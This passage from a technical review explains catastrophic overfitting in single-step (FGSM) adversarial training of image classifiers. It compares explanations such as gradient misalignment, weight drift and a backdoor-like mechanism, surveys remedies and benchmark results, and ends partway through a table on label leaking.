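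Alignment is high at the start of training, which helps explain why the collapse comes late. The untrained ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment is at least 0.5 in a randomly initialised network with one convolutional layer and very many filters. Training with FGSM can therefore make a new network somewhat robust before the loss becomes too curved.

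Shallow networks can collapse too. A network with a single layer of four filters, trained with a budget of 10/255, collapsed around epoch 6. One of its filters had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. The researchers could not find any such filter in the deep networks.

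Wong and colleagues had proposed that a random start helps because a network needs to train on changes of every size up to the limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by making PGD training move every pixel up or down by exactly the full budget. The network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so varying the size of the changes was evidently not essential.

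They argued instead that a random start helps by making the change smaller. Some pixels start on one side of the original value and finish short of the limit on the other. With a step of size α, the typical change per pixel (the root mean square) is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\epsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - \tfrac{1}{6\epsilon}\alpha^3}$$

With ε = 8/255 and the recommended step of 10/255, random-start FGSM changes each pixel by about 7/255 on average, whereas plain FGSM changes every pixel by 8/255. A straight-line estimate of the loss is more accurate over a smaller change. With a step of 16/255, the average rises to 8/255, and Wong and colleagues' random-start run collapsed at that step size.

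If size is what matters, plain FGSM with a smaller step should work as well as FGSM with a random start, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it does. With early stopping, plain FGSM reached 36.4% robust accuracy with a step of 8/255 and 45.4% with a step of 7/255, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with a random start.

### Weak spots inside the budget

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) examines the points between an original image and its FGSM example. A collapsed network can classify both the original image and the full-size FGSM example correctly but misclassify a point between them. Shrinking the FGSM change, which should make it less harmful, can therefore make it more harmful. The loss then has the shape of the curve in the one-number example. PGD finds these weak spots because it takes smaller steps.

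To measure this, Kim and colleagues took the images that a network classified correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and checked 100 points in between for each one. They called the share of images with an error at any of these points the distortion. They then followed a random-start FGSM run for up to 200 epochs:

1. At epoch 22, distortion appeared and accuracy under PGD-7 fell sharply.
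2. From epoch 45 to epoch 72, distortion was gone and PGD-7 accuracy recovered.
3. After epoch 72, distortion came back and the network never regained its robustness.

In this run, distortion and vulnerability appeared, disappeared and returned together, which is better evidence of a link than a single collapse would be. The trained networks averaged 84.5% accuracy on unmodified test images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.1% under 50-step PGD. No other training method in the comparison produced networks that were more accurate on FGSM examples than on unmodified images.

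Other measurements also show that the harmful changes move inside the budget when a network collapses. Wong and colleagues found that PGD changes tend to lie near the limit against a healthy network and to be smaller against a collapsed one. In a 30-epoch FGSM run in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020), the changes made by a ten-step attack shrank as the network collapsed around epoch 23.

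Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed length of the FGSM step rather than its direction. This is compatible with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's findings, because a loss that rises and falls within the perturbation budget also has gradients that point in different directions.

### The collapse, batch by batch

Most studies test robustness once per epoch, so the collapse looks instantaneous. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches. Training was planned for 100 epochs, but robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds.

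| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy (PGD-10) | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Clean accuracy probably rose because the network was in effect training on unaltered images. Weak attacks also did not reveal the failure. In Pan's tests, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% after the collapse.

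With more frequent checkpoints, Pan found that the steep part of the fall lasted about 75 batches and that some images became vulnerable much earlier. Of the validation images that the network initially classified correctly under attack, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The network had tended to classify these images correctly by only a narrow margin before any attack. Images failed in a similar order in a separately trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

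The collapse also came with some warning, since the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. This sign is easy to miss because detecting it requires running a multi-step attack many times per epoch. Pan also looked for warnings in the per-epoch records of 11 earlier collapses, but simple statistical indicators detected them in only three.

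#### Weights that drift

Pan also asked why training does not correct the problem. To find out, Pan compared the current weights *w* with a running average of recent weights, *w̄*, which changes slowly. The average kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 while the current weights collapsed. Pan then tested networks on the straight line between the two:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w-\bar{w})$$

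At α = 0 the network uses the average weights, and at α = 1 it uses the current ones. After the collapse, moving from α = 0 to α = 1 removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy, but the training loss, measured with a fresh one-step attack at every point, stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Ordinary weight updates follow the slope of the training loss, so if the loss is almost flat along this line, they hardly push the weights back towards the robust region.

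The 7.5% change may be larger than it appears. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which penalizes complete certainty and keeps the loss well above zero. By a rough calculation, the smoothed loss for ten classes cannot go below about 1.4, and guessing evenly between the classes gives 2.3. If Pan's figure includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is about a sixth of that range.

A flat loss also does more to explain why the weights do not return than why they left. Pan attributes the drift to random noise in the updates, but reports that in plain FGSM training it has a consistent bias, which eventually pulls the average along. Something therefore seems to push the weights in a particular direction, and a nearly flat loss does not by itself explain what does.

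### A comparison with backdoors

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images, and the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. A related technique makes a dataset "unlearnable" by adding patterns to all of its images while keeping the correct labels. A network trained on those images learns the patterns and does badly on ordinary photographs.

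Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of a backdoor. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate each change to an input, so the change can carry information about the class. A network could learn to read the class from the change through a separate internal pathway. It would then do well on FGSM examples without becoming robust.

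Zhao and colleagues' results at a budget of 16/255 fit this pattern. A ResNet-18 trained with random-start FGSM collapsed at epoch 13 and finished with 80.8% clean accuracy, 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD-10. To test for a class signal, they kept a running average of the FGSM changes for each class and added a penalty when individual changes resembled the average for their class. With the penalty, the network did not collapse and finished with 34.0% accuracy under PGD-10.

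Another of their results is harder to explain by a class signal. FGSM changes for different classes were clearly distinct in a healthy network but overlapped almost completely in a collapsed one. If the collapsed network were using the changes to identify the class, one might expect them to become more distinct. Zhao and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign that the separate pathway dominates the gradient, and say the class signal may be only a small part of each change.

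They also found that collapsed networks contain outliers, which are individual weights far from their layer's average. After one epoch of fine-tuning on unaltered images, training was stable again for a time, though they report that the collapse tends to return.

### Which explanation is right?

The explanations agree that after the collapse, FGSM no longer finds the harmful changes that still exist within the budget, and the network stops learning to resist them. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) provided early evidence of this, showing that the one-step attack stopped producing useful adversarial examples during training on MNIST. The explanations differ on what causes the collapse.

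Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse by penalising misaligned gradients, Kim and colleagues by choosing a step length for each image, and Zhao and colleagues by discouraging outlying weights. Each remedy fits the explanation behind it, but these explanations cannot all be the sole cause, so the remedies' success does not establish why the collapse happens.

The loss function probably stops being locally linear before robustness collapses, and this contributes to the collapse. In Pan's runs, the FGSM and PGD directions began to diverge hundreds of batches before robustness fell, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that the agreement between these directions closely follows gradient alignment. This doesn't explain why the loss function becomes so curved.

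Zhao and colleagues' outliers suggest that a limited set of weights causes most of the damage, whereas Pan found the damage spread widely. Restoring the most-changed 20% of Pan's network to its earlier state raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with the original 40.9%. Both findings may still be right, because Pan restored whole blocks of weights rather than individual outliers, and the studies used different budgets and starting points for the attack.

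Three experiments would help to separate the explanations:

- **Reset only the outlying weights of a collapsed network.** If robustness returns, the outliers are doing the damage. If it does not, Pan's picture of widespread change is more likely.
- **Move FGSM changes between images of different classes.** If the changes carry a class signal, a collapsed network should often choose the class of the image that the change came from. A curved loss alone gives no reason to expect this.
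- **Restart training several times from a checkpoint just before the collapse, with the batches in a different order each time.** Random drift should take the weights in different directions and make the timing vary. A consistent push should produce similar paths.

### When the collapse happens

All the runs in this table used a one-step attack:

| Run | Start of attack | Budget | Planned epochs | Onset of collapse |
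|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Zero | 8/255 | 30 | Around epoch 23 |
| CIFAR-10, Pan | Zero | 8/255 | 100 | Epochs 19 to 21 |
| CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues | Random | 8/255 | 200 | Epoch 22, then for good around epoch 72 |
| CIFAR-10, *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* | Random | 8/255 | 100 | Before epoch 70 in all 25 runs |
| ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Random | 6/255 | 15 | Around epoch 3 |

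A random start usually delays the collapse but does not prevent it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), FGSM training collapsed around epoch 20 on CIFAR-10 without a random start and only after epoch 70 with one.

In the CIFAR-10 runs by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, Pan, and Kim and colleagues in the table, the collapse came at epoch 19 or later, so a 15-epoch run like that of Wong and colleagues would have ended first. Ending before a collapse does not mean that the training method is stable. At the larger budget of 16/255, the network that Zhao and colleagues trained collapsed at epoch 13. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* reports two 30-epoch random-start runs with the same recommended settings. One collapsed around epoch 26 and never recovered. The other showed no collapse in the per-epoch results, but measurements every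 ten batches showed that it had also collapsed during the last five epochs and recovered almost at once. Incidental details can determine which of these happens. When Pan added extra measurements to the training code, the sequence of random numbers changed, and so did the set of seeds that collapsed.

#### Budget and attack step

A larger perturbation budget makes the collapse more likely, because the loss has to stay close to linear over a greater distance. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, plain FGSM worked up to a budget of 6/255 and random-start FGSM up to 9/255. At 10/255, random-start FGSM ended with 0% robust accuracy.

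The limit also depends on the dataset, and a 15-epoch schedule is not always short enough to prevent collapse. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, both plain and random-start FGSM training ended with almost no robustness at 8/255 after 15 epochs. On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but random-start FGSM did at 6/255, finishing with 0.1% robust accuracy compared with 20.6% for plain FGSM. This reverses the usual pattern, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds.

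A second attack step reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't eliminate it. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, training with two-step PGD averaged 9.9% robust accuracy over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs stayed robust and others collapsed. Ten-step PGD averaged 33.2%. "Free" adversarial training, which takes one full-size step per weight update, ended with 0%.

The attack's step size matters even when the budget stays the same. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* found that random-start FGSM with the usual step of 10/255 eventually collapsed on a long conventional schedule, while a step of 7/255 did not. The training images also matter. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained networks on separate subsets of CIFAR-10. As the step size increased, training collapsed first on the subsets whose images had large gradients.

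#### Learning rate

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* suggests that a low learning rate late in training lets a network overfit more easily to the one-step attack. Its 100-epoch schedule cut the learning rate at epochs 50 and 75, and no run got past epoch 70. In Kim and colleagues' run, the permanent collapse came about 12 epochs after the first cut.

Training can also collapse without a cut in the learning rate. Some of the 25 runs collapsed before epoch 50, and Kim and colleagues saw their first collapse at epoch 22, long before any cut. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a short cyclic schedule can prevent collapse by ending training before it happens. These studies changed both run length and learning rate, so they do not show how much each contributes.

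#### What this means for a single epoch

One epoch of CIFAR-10 training would end long before any of the collapses recorded on that dataset, but an epoch of another dataset can contain far more images. The ImageNet run that collapsed around epoch 3 had by then processed about as many images as 77 epochs of CIFAR-10. A single pass over hundreds of millions of images with a one-step attack would be long enough for a collapse. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps in their single pass over 300 million images, so their result does not show that one step would be safe at that scale.

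## Which methods prevent the collapse, and what do they cost?

Several methods keep one-step adversarial training from collapsing, and some add almost nothing to its running time. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, the best of these methods reach about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, about half a point below multi-step PGD training, and take roughly 40% as long. Some also work in runs of 15 to 30 epochs.

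The simplest remedy is to stop training just before the collapse, but this gives up a lot of robustness at large perturbation budgets. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.2% robust accuracy from random-start FGSM with early stopping, compared with 30.7% from ten-step PGD. A better remedy has to keep the one-step attack useful until the end of training.

### Stronger noise without clipping

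Wong and colleagues' random-start FGSM adds noise no larger than the budget, takes one step, and clips the result back to the budget. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, doubled the noise and left out the clipping. Their method, N-FGSM, treats each batch as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −2ε and 2ε to every pixel value.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass on the noisy image to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
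3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Run a forward and a backward pass on the result, and update the weights.

With a budget of 8/255, N-FGSM can move a pixel 24 brightness steps from its original value during training, three times as far as the attacker may move it in tests. The extra noise requires no additional passes, so N-FGSM takes the same amount of compute as plain FGSM.

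Clipping would cancel much of the attack. If the noise raises a pixel by 16 steps, the attack then moves it to either 24 or 8 steps above its original value. Clipping sets it to 8 in both cases, so the gradient has no effect on that pixel.

Larger attack steps also need more noise. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, noise up to ε with a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy, but raising the step to 1.5ε gave 0%. Robust accuracy was also 0% with a step of 1.25ε when the noise was limited to 0.5ε.

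N-FGSM avoids the collapse even though it makes the change to each image larger, typically about 12/255 per pixel compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. This is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's argument that a random start helps by making the change smaller. Size alone therefore can't explain why noise helps. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss around each image. The loss surface they plotted was close to linear after N-FGSM training but badly distorted after plain or random-start FGSM.

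### A penalty on misaligned gradients

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, acts on the curved loss directly. It adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a randomly altered copy disagree, so that training minimises

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\left[1-\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right]$$

Here δ is the FGSM change, η is a random change within the budget, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the two gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero.

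GradAlign takes about three times as much compute as plain FGSM because its penalty depends on the gradients at both *x* and *x* + η. Computing each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Reducing the penalty also requires double backpropagation, which differentiates through those backward passes to find how each weight affects the gradients.

The weight λ also needs tuning. The default for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 0.2, which worked for 30 epochs, but the network collapsed on a longer schedule, so de Jorge and colleagues raised λ to 0.632. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, they found no competitive setting for a larger network at 6/255 or above, and in some runs the network ended up giving nearly every image the same label. N-FGSM also needed adjusting, but only at the largest budgets.

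### Tests at 15 and 30 epochs

The same study compared these methods using Wong and colleagues' short cyclic schedule, which ran for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy against a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts, averaged over three seeds. The compute figures for PGD training come from counting passes.

| Training method | Cost relative to FGSM | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
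|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random-start FGSM | 1 | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| GradAlign | 3 | 48.1% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| PGD-2 | 1.5 | 49.6% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| PGD-10 | 5.5 | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign with a third of the compute. Its robust accuracy was about three percentage points below PGD-10's at the usual perturbation budget and more than four points below at 16/255. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, robust accuracy was 44.4% for N-FGSM, 44.1% for GradAlign and again zero for plain FGSM.

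When N-FGSM was trained on a long conventional schedule, the best checkpoint reached 48.5%, less than half a point above the 30-epoch result. The final weights reached only 36.6% because of robust overfitting, although the network never collapsed.

On SVHN, de Jorge and colleagues trained for 15 epochs. At 8/255, N-FGSM reached 45.6% robust accuracy and GradAlign 43.9%, while plain and random-start FGSM both ended below 1%. PGD-10 reached 54.0%, more than eight points above either stable one-step method.

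N-FGSM's advantage was smaller in 15-epoch runs on ImageNet. At 2/255 and 4/255, N-FGSM was within half a point of plain FGSM. At 6/255, plain FGSM collapsed to 0.1%, while random-start FGSM kept 16.5% and N-FGSM 17.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the reverse at that budget, with random-start FGSM collapsing and plain FGSM staying robust. Which method fails at 6/255 seems to depend on details of the run. De Jorge and colleagues also improved N-FGSM at 4/255 and 6/255 by changing the learning rate schedule.

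### Starting from earlier attacks

FGSM-PGI, the method of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, starts the attack on each training image from the change it made to that image in the previous epoch, instead of from random noise. Each epoch adds only one step, but the steps build on each other, somewhat like a PGD attack spread over many epochs. An extra loss term keeps the network's prediction on the new attacked image close to its prediction at the attack's starting point.

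The main drawback is memory use, because the stored changes take as much room as the dataset. For CIFAR-10 that is about 154 million numbers, or 0.6 GB at four bytes each. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, the total is about 770 GB. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao measured peak graphics-card memory of 2.54 GB for FGSM-PGI and 1.39 GB for N-FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more and larger images, the figures were 18.57 GB and 4.56 GB.

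FGSM-UAP solves the memory problem by storing fewer perturbations. It starts its attacks from a small set that many images share, and it used 4.58 GB on Tiny-ImageNet. Its AutoAttack accuracy there was 18.9%, compared with 19.6% for FGSM-PGI.

### A step size that follows the curvature

N-FGSM uses the same noise and step throughout training, and settings that work on one dataset can fail on another. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues found that a network trained with N-FGSM had only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their method, SORA, adjusts the attack step during training.

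SORA estimates the curvature of the loss from gradients that training computes anyway. Every one-step attack starts with the gradient *g* at the starting point. The weight update that follows runs a backward pass on the attacked image, and extending that pass to the pixels gives a second gradient, *g′*. SORA compares the two:

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

If the loss is linear along the attack, the slope does not change and *v* is 1. If the loss has flattened out, *v* is close to 0, and if it has started to fall, *v* is negative. SORA keeps a running average of *v* over recent batches. While that average is below 1, the largest step allowed on the next batch is

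$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\epsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right)$$

on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The step for each colour value is then a random number between 0 and α*. With a budget of 8/255, the limit stays at its maximum of 16/255 until *v* falls below about 0.68. It is about 10/255 when *v* is 0.5, and about 5/255 when *v* is 0.

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive limit α* stayed at its maximum for almost all of training, so SORA was in effect FGSM with random step sizes. On PathMNIST, the limit kept changing, and the network reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive limit, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random variation between pixels made almost no difference. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM.

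The SORA experiments used the same settings for SORA on every dataset and the best published settings for each rival method. A search for better settings for several rivals found none that worked well on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets, such as CIFAR-10.

Comparing *g* and *g′* also gives early warning of collapse. In one plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the cosine between them began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. This check needs no extra passes, unlike Pan's, which required repeated multi-step attacks. With the usual batches of 128 images, batch 3,775 falls in the tenth epoch, earlier than the other CIFAR-10 collapses at this budget. Even a 15-epoch run of plain FGSM may therefore be too long.

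### A more pessimistic loss

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* leaves the attack unchanged and replaces the loss. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's raw scores for each class. The cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in classification, is a convex function of these scores, and its curvature is never more than 1/2. A parabola that starts at the clean image and has that curvature can therefore never lie below the true loss:

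$$L(f(x+\delta)) \;\le\; L(f(x)) + \left(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\right)^{T}\nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2$$

Training minimises the right-hand side. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images, the second penalises changes in the scores that raise the loss, and the third penalises any large change in the scores. The method needs an extra forward pass on the clean image, but no extra attack step.

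In 100-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, the new loss raised N-FGSM's AutoAttack accuracy from 45.2% to 47.0% and its training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. It also raised the accuracy of GradAlign from 45.8% to 47.3% and of ten-step PGD from 48.3% to 49.9%, but it did not improve FGSM-PGI, which was already the strongest one-step method in that group.

Random-start FGSM got worse with the new loss, falling from 43.3% to 38.5%. The paper's explanation is that this method often produces poor adversarial examples, and smoothing the loss around them doesn't help. The new loss is therefore better suited to methods that are already stable.

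### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan lets the collapse begin and then undoes it, using as a backup the running average of the weights, which often survives a collapse. The guard works like this:

1. After every batch, update the average: 99.95% of the old average plus 0.05% of the current weights.
2. After every epoch, attack 1,000 held-out images with PGD-10 and record the accuracy of the current weights.
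3. If that accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, replace the current weights with the average.
4. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and stop after five resets.

The threshold of 8 points lies in a narrow gap. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in every collapse it fell at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch. Missing that epoch can ruin the run. One network finished with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with a threshold of 8, but with 7.9% with a threshold of 10, because the run reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged.

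Pan applied the guard to a strong but unstable one-step method that penalises differences between the network's scores for clean and attacked images. Without the guard, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended at about 7.5% under AutoAttack, while the other two averaged 50.7%. With the guard, all four runs stayed robust and averaged 50.45%. However, the guard acted in only one of them, and four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. A control run gives better evidence that the reset itself helps. In that run, Pan reset the weights at a fixed epoch without any detector, and the network reached 50.0%.

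A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest of the faster one-step methods and about 2 for multi-step PGD. Most of the extra time comes from the training method, which needs three forward passes per batch. Pan counts the guard as no extra computation because the benchmark's procedure already includes the PGD-10 check. Adding that check to plain FGSM would take about 10% more passes per epoch.

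The guard doesn't work with every method. Under plain FGSM training, the average also drifts, and the guarded run reached only 38.3%. In another collapsed run, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on test images disappeared, so the guard would not have triggered. The guarded method beat multi-step PGD by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet, but the guard never triggered in those runs. The gains came from the training loss, whose weights Pan had to tune for each dataset.

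### Over twenty methods under the same conditions

The figures so far come from studies with different networks, schedules and ways of choosing the final weights. In FastAT Benchmark, Pan and Yao removed most of these differences. They reimplemented over twenty methods and trained each for 100 epochs with three random seeds and no extra data. All methods used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet.

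The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The spread is the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy across the three seeds.

| Method | AutoAttack accuracy | Spread (points) | Training time (seconds) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 0.15 | 7,027 | 1.39 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 0.15 | 2,605 | 1.40 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 0.08 | 2,647 | 2.54 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 0.38 | 1,824 | 1.95 |
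| GradAlign | 47.99% | 0.62 | 5,612 | 2.01 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 0.41 | 1,941 | 1.39 |
| Random-start FGSM (FGSM-RS) | 43.09% | 5.33 | 1,902 | 1.39 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 0.30 | 1,996 | 1.39 |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 25.27 | 2,943 | 2.50 |

LIET removes label information during training. FGSM-RS-CS adds a term that penalizes sudden changes in the loss. ELLE, like GradAlign, encourages the loss to be locally linear.

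LIET came within half a point of PGD in robustness and took 37% as long. FGSM-RS-CS was almost two points behind PGD but took only 26% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET slightly beat PGD, 19.88% to 19.77%, and took 40% as long. GradAlign took longer than PGD there (35,944 seconds against 28,573) and was less robust.

The one-step methods all use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the averaged version of PGD. The benchmark also lists PGD at 44.3%, apparently without averaging, and even N-FGSM has higher accuracy than that. Averaging raised PGD's accuracy by six points and its training time by about 1%.

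#### Rescued runs

Plain FGSM's runs may have collapsed despite its 37.3% result, since the same setup collapsed with every seed in Pan's later runs. In de Jorge and colleagues' 30-epoch runs, the final FGSM network had no robustness.

The benchmark gives a higher figure because it uses a checkpoint selected during training instead of the final weights. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 training images, tested the network on them with PGD-10 during training, and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. If a run collapses at epoch 20, the kept checkpoint can still be a robust one from before the collapse. Weight averaging also helps. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, the current weights collapsed, but the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of the runs and never collapsed in the other seven.

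Keeping the best checkpoint from a run is a sensible way to choose a network for use, and it takes little extra compute. But the benchmark score then measures only that checkpoint, so we can't tell from it whether a method prevents the collapse.

#### Unstable methods

Results also differed widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. ELLE's standard deviation of 25 points would be consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Random-start FGSM varied by 5 points. Three runs are too few to detect an occasional failure. If a method collapses in none of them, its true collapse rate could still be as high as 63%, by the same calculation that gives 53% for Pan's four runs.

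A method can also be stable on one dataset and fail on another. NuAT penalises differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images across a whole batch. It had the highest score of any one-step method on CIFAR-10, at 50.1%, but scored 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. Multi-step PGD with averaging reached 26.9% and 19.8% on those two datasets.

#### The benchmark's authors and their own methods

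Pan and Yao helped devise several of the methods they compare, including LIET and FGSM-UAP with its two variants. They also helped devise the CR attack, the benchmark's second strong test, and Pan later proposed the weight-reset guard. They may have implemented their own methods better than the others because they know them better.

The CIFAR-10 results do not suggest strong favouritism, since NuAT scored slightly above LIET and FGSM-PGI only 0.1 points below it. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* also ranked FGSM-PGI above FGSM-UAP and N-FGSM in separate tests, as the benchmark does. Those tests did not include LIET, so its score still needs an independent check. Pan and Yao have published their code and settings, so others can run one.

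### From 100 epochs to one

The benchmark shows that one attack step can be enough when training runs for 100 epochs, but not that a single epoch can be enough. By the counting formula, 100 epochs of a basic one-step method take as much compute as 25 epochs of PGD-7.

N-FGSM offers the best evidence that fewer epochs are enough. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.4% after 30 epochs in de Jorge and colleagues' tests, and 45.2% after 100 epochs in the tests of the quadratic bound. The settings differ slightly, but the extra 70 epochs seem to have added less than a percentage point. The benchmark's 47.8% is higher, probably because of weight averaging and label smoothing. These figures are not evidence of how N-FGSM would perform after five epochs or one.

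Some of the remedies could not work in a single epoch without modification. FGSM-PGI starts from the change it made to the same image in an earlier epoch, which a single-epoch run doesn't have. Pan's guard checks the network only at the end of each epoch, when a single-epoch run is already over. The guard also uses an average over roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10.

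N-FGSM, GradAlign, SORA and the quadratic bound need only the current batch or recent ones, so their design allows training in a single pass. There would be little collapse for them to prevent in one epoch of CIFAR-10, but they could matter in a pass over hundreds of millions of images. A guard that checks the network for collapse every few thousand batches could also work at that scale. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten attack steps, and by their counting method, using one instead would reduce the compute per image from 27 forward passes to 9.

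## How can real robustness be told apart from hidden weakness?

The most practical test is to attack the network with several different methods, including one that ignores its gradients, and to count an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. If a network has a hidden weakness, some attacks will fail almost completely while others succeed. For very small networks, an exact search can determine whether any allowed change to an image fools the network, without relying on an attack. Networks trained with one-step attacks need especially careful testing, because training can lower their loss by weakening the attack instead of making the network robust.

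### How one-step training misled researchers

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network on one-step attacks. They attacked half of the images in each batch, with a random budget of up to 16/255 for each image. The attack pushed each image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

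| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step, towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Ten steps, towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Ten steps, away from the correct class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The network was almost as accurate against the kind of attack used in training as it was on unmodified images, but it was no better than an ordinary network against ten-step attacks. The run processed as many images as 187 passes over ImageNet, so the weakness was not caused by too little training.

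Kurakin and colleagues also found that when they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified attacked images more accurately than unmodified ones. They called this label leaking. The network learns to identify the correct label from FGSM's simple, predictable changes, much as Zhao and colleagues later suggested for catastrophic overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image when the attack doesn't use that label.

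The effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the true label, so Kurakin and colleagues advised against testing robustness with FGSM. The effect had been easy to miss on smaller datasets. For example, an earlier MNIST network leaked only 79 labels out of 10,000, far fewer than the errors the attack caused. Kim and colleagues' collapsed networks showed the same warning sign.

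Label leaking cannot explain the results in the table, because that training attack did not use the true label. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied the same network and found another problem. A network can reach a low loss on one-step attacks in two ways:

$$L(x+\delta_{\text{one-step}}) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad L(x+\delta_{\text{one-step}}) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

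The training loss is low in both cases. On the left, the network is robust because no permitted change does much harm. On the right, harmful changes exist, but the one-step attack doesn't find them.

Tramèr and colleagues compared four attacks on the network at a budget of 16/256:

| Attack | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One gradient step | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, calculated on a different, undefended network | 36.3% |
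| Two gradient steps | 58.3% |
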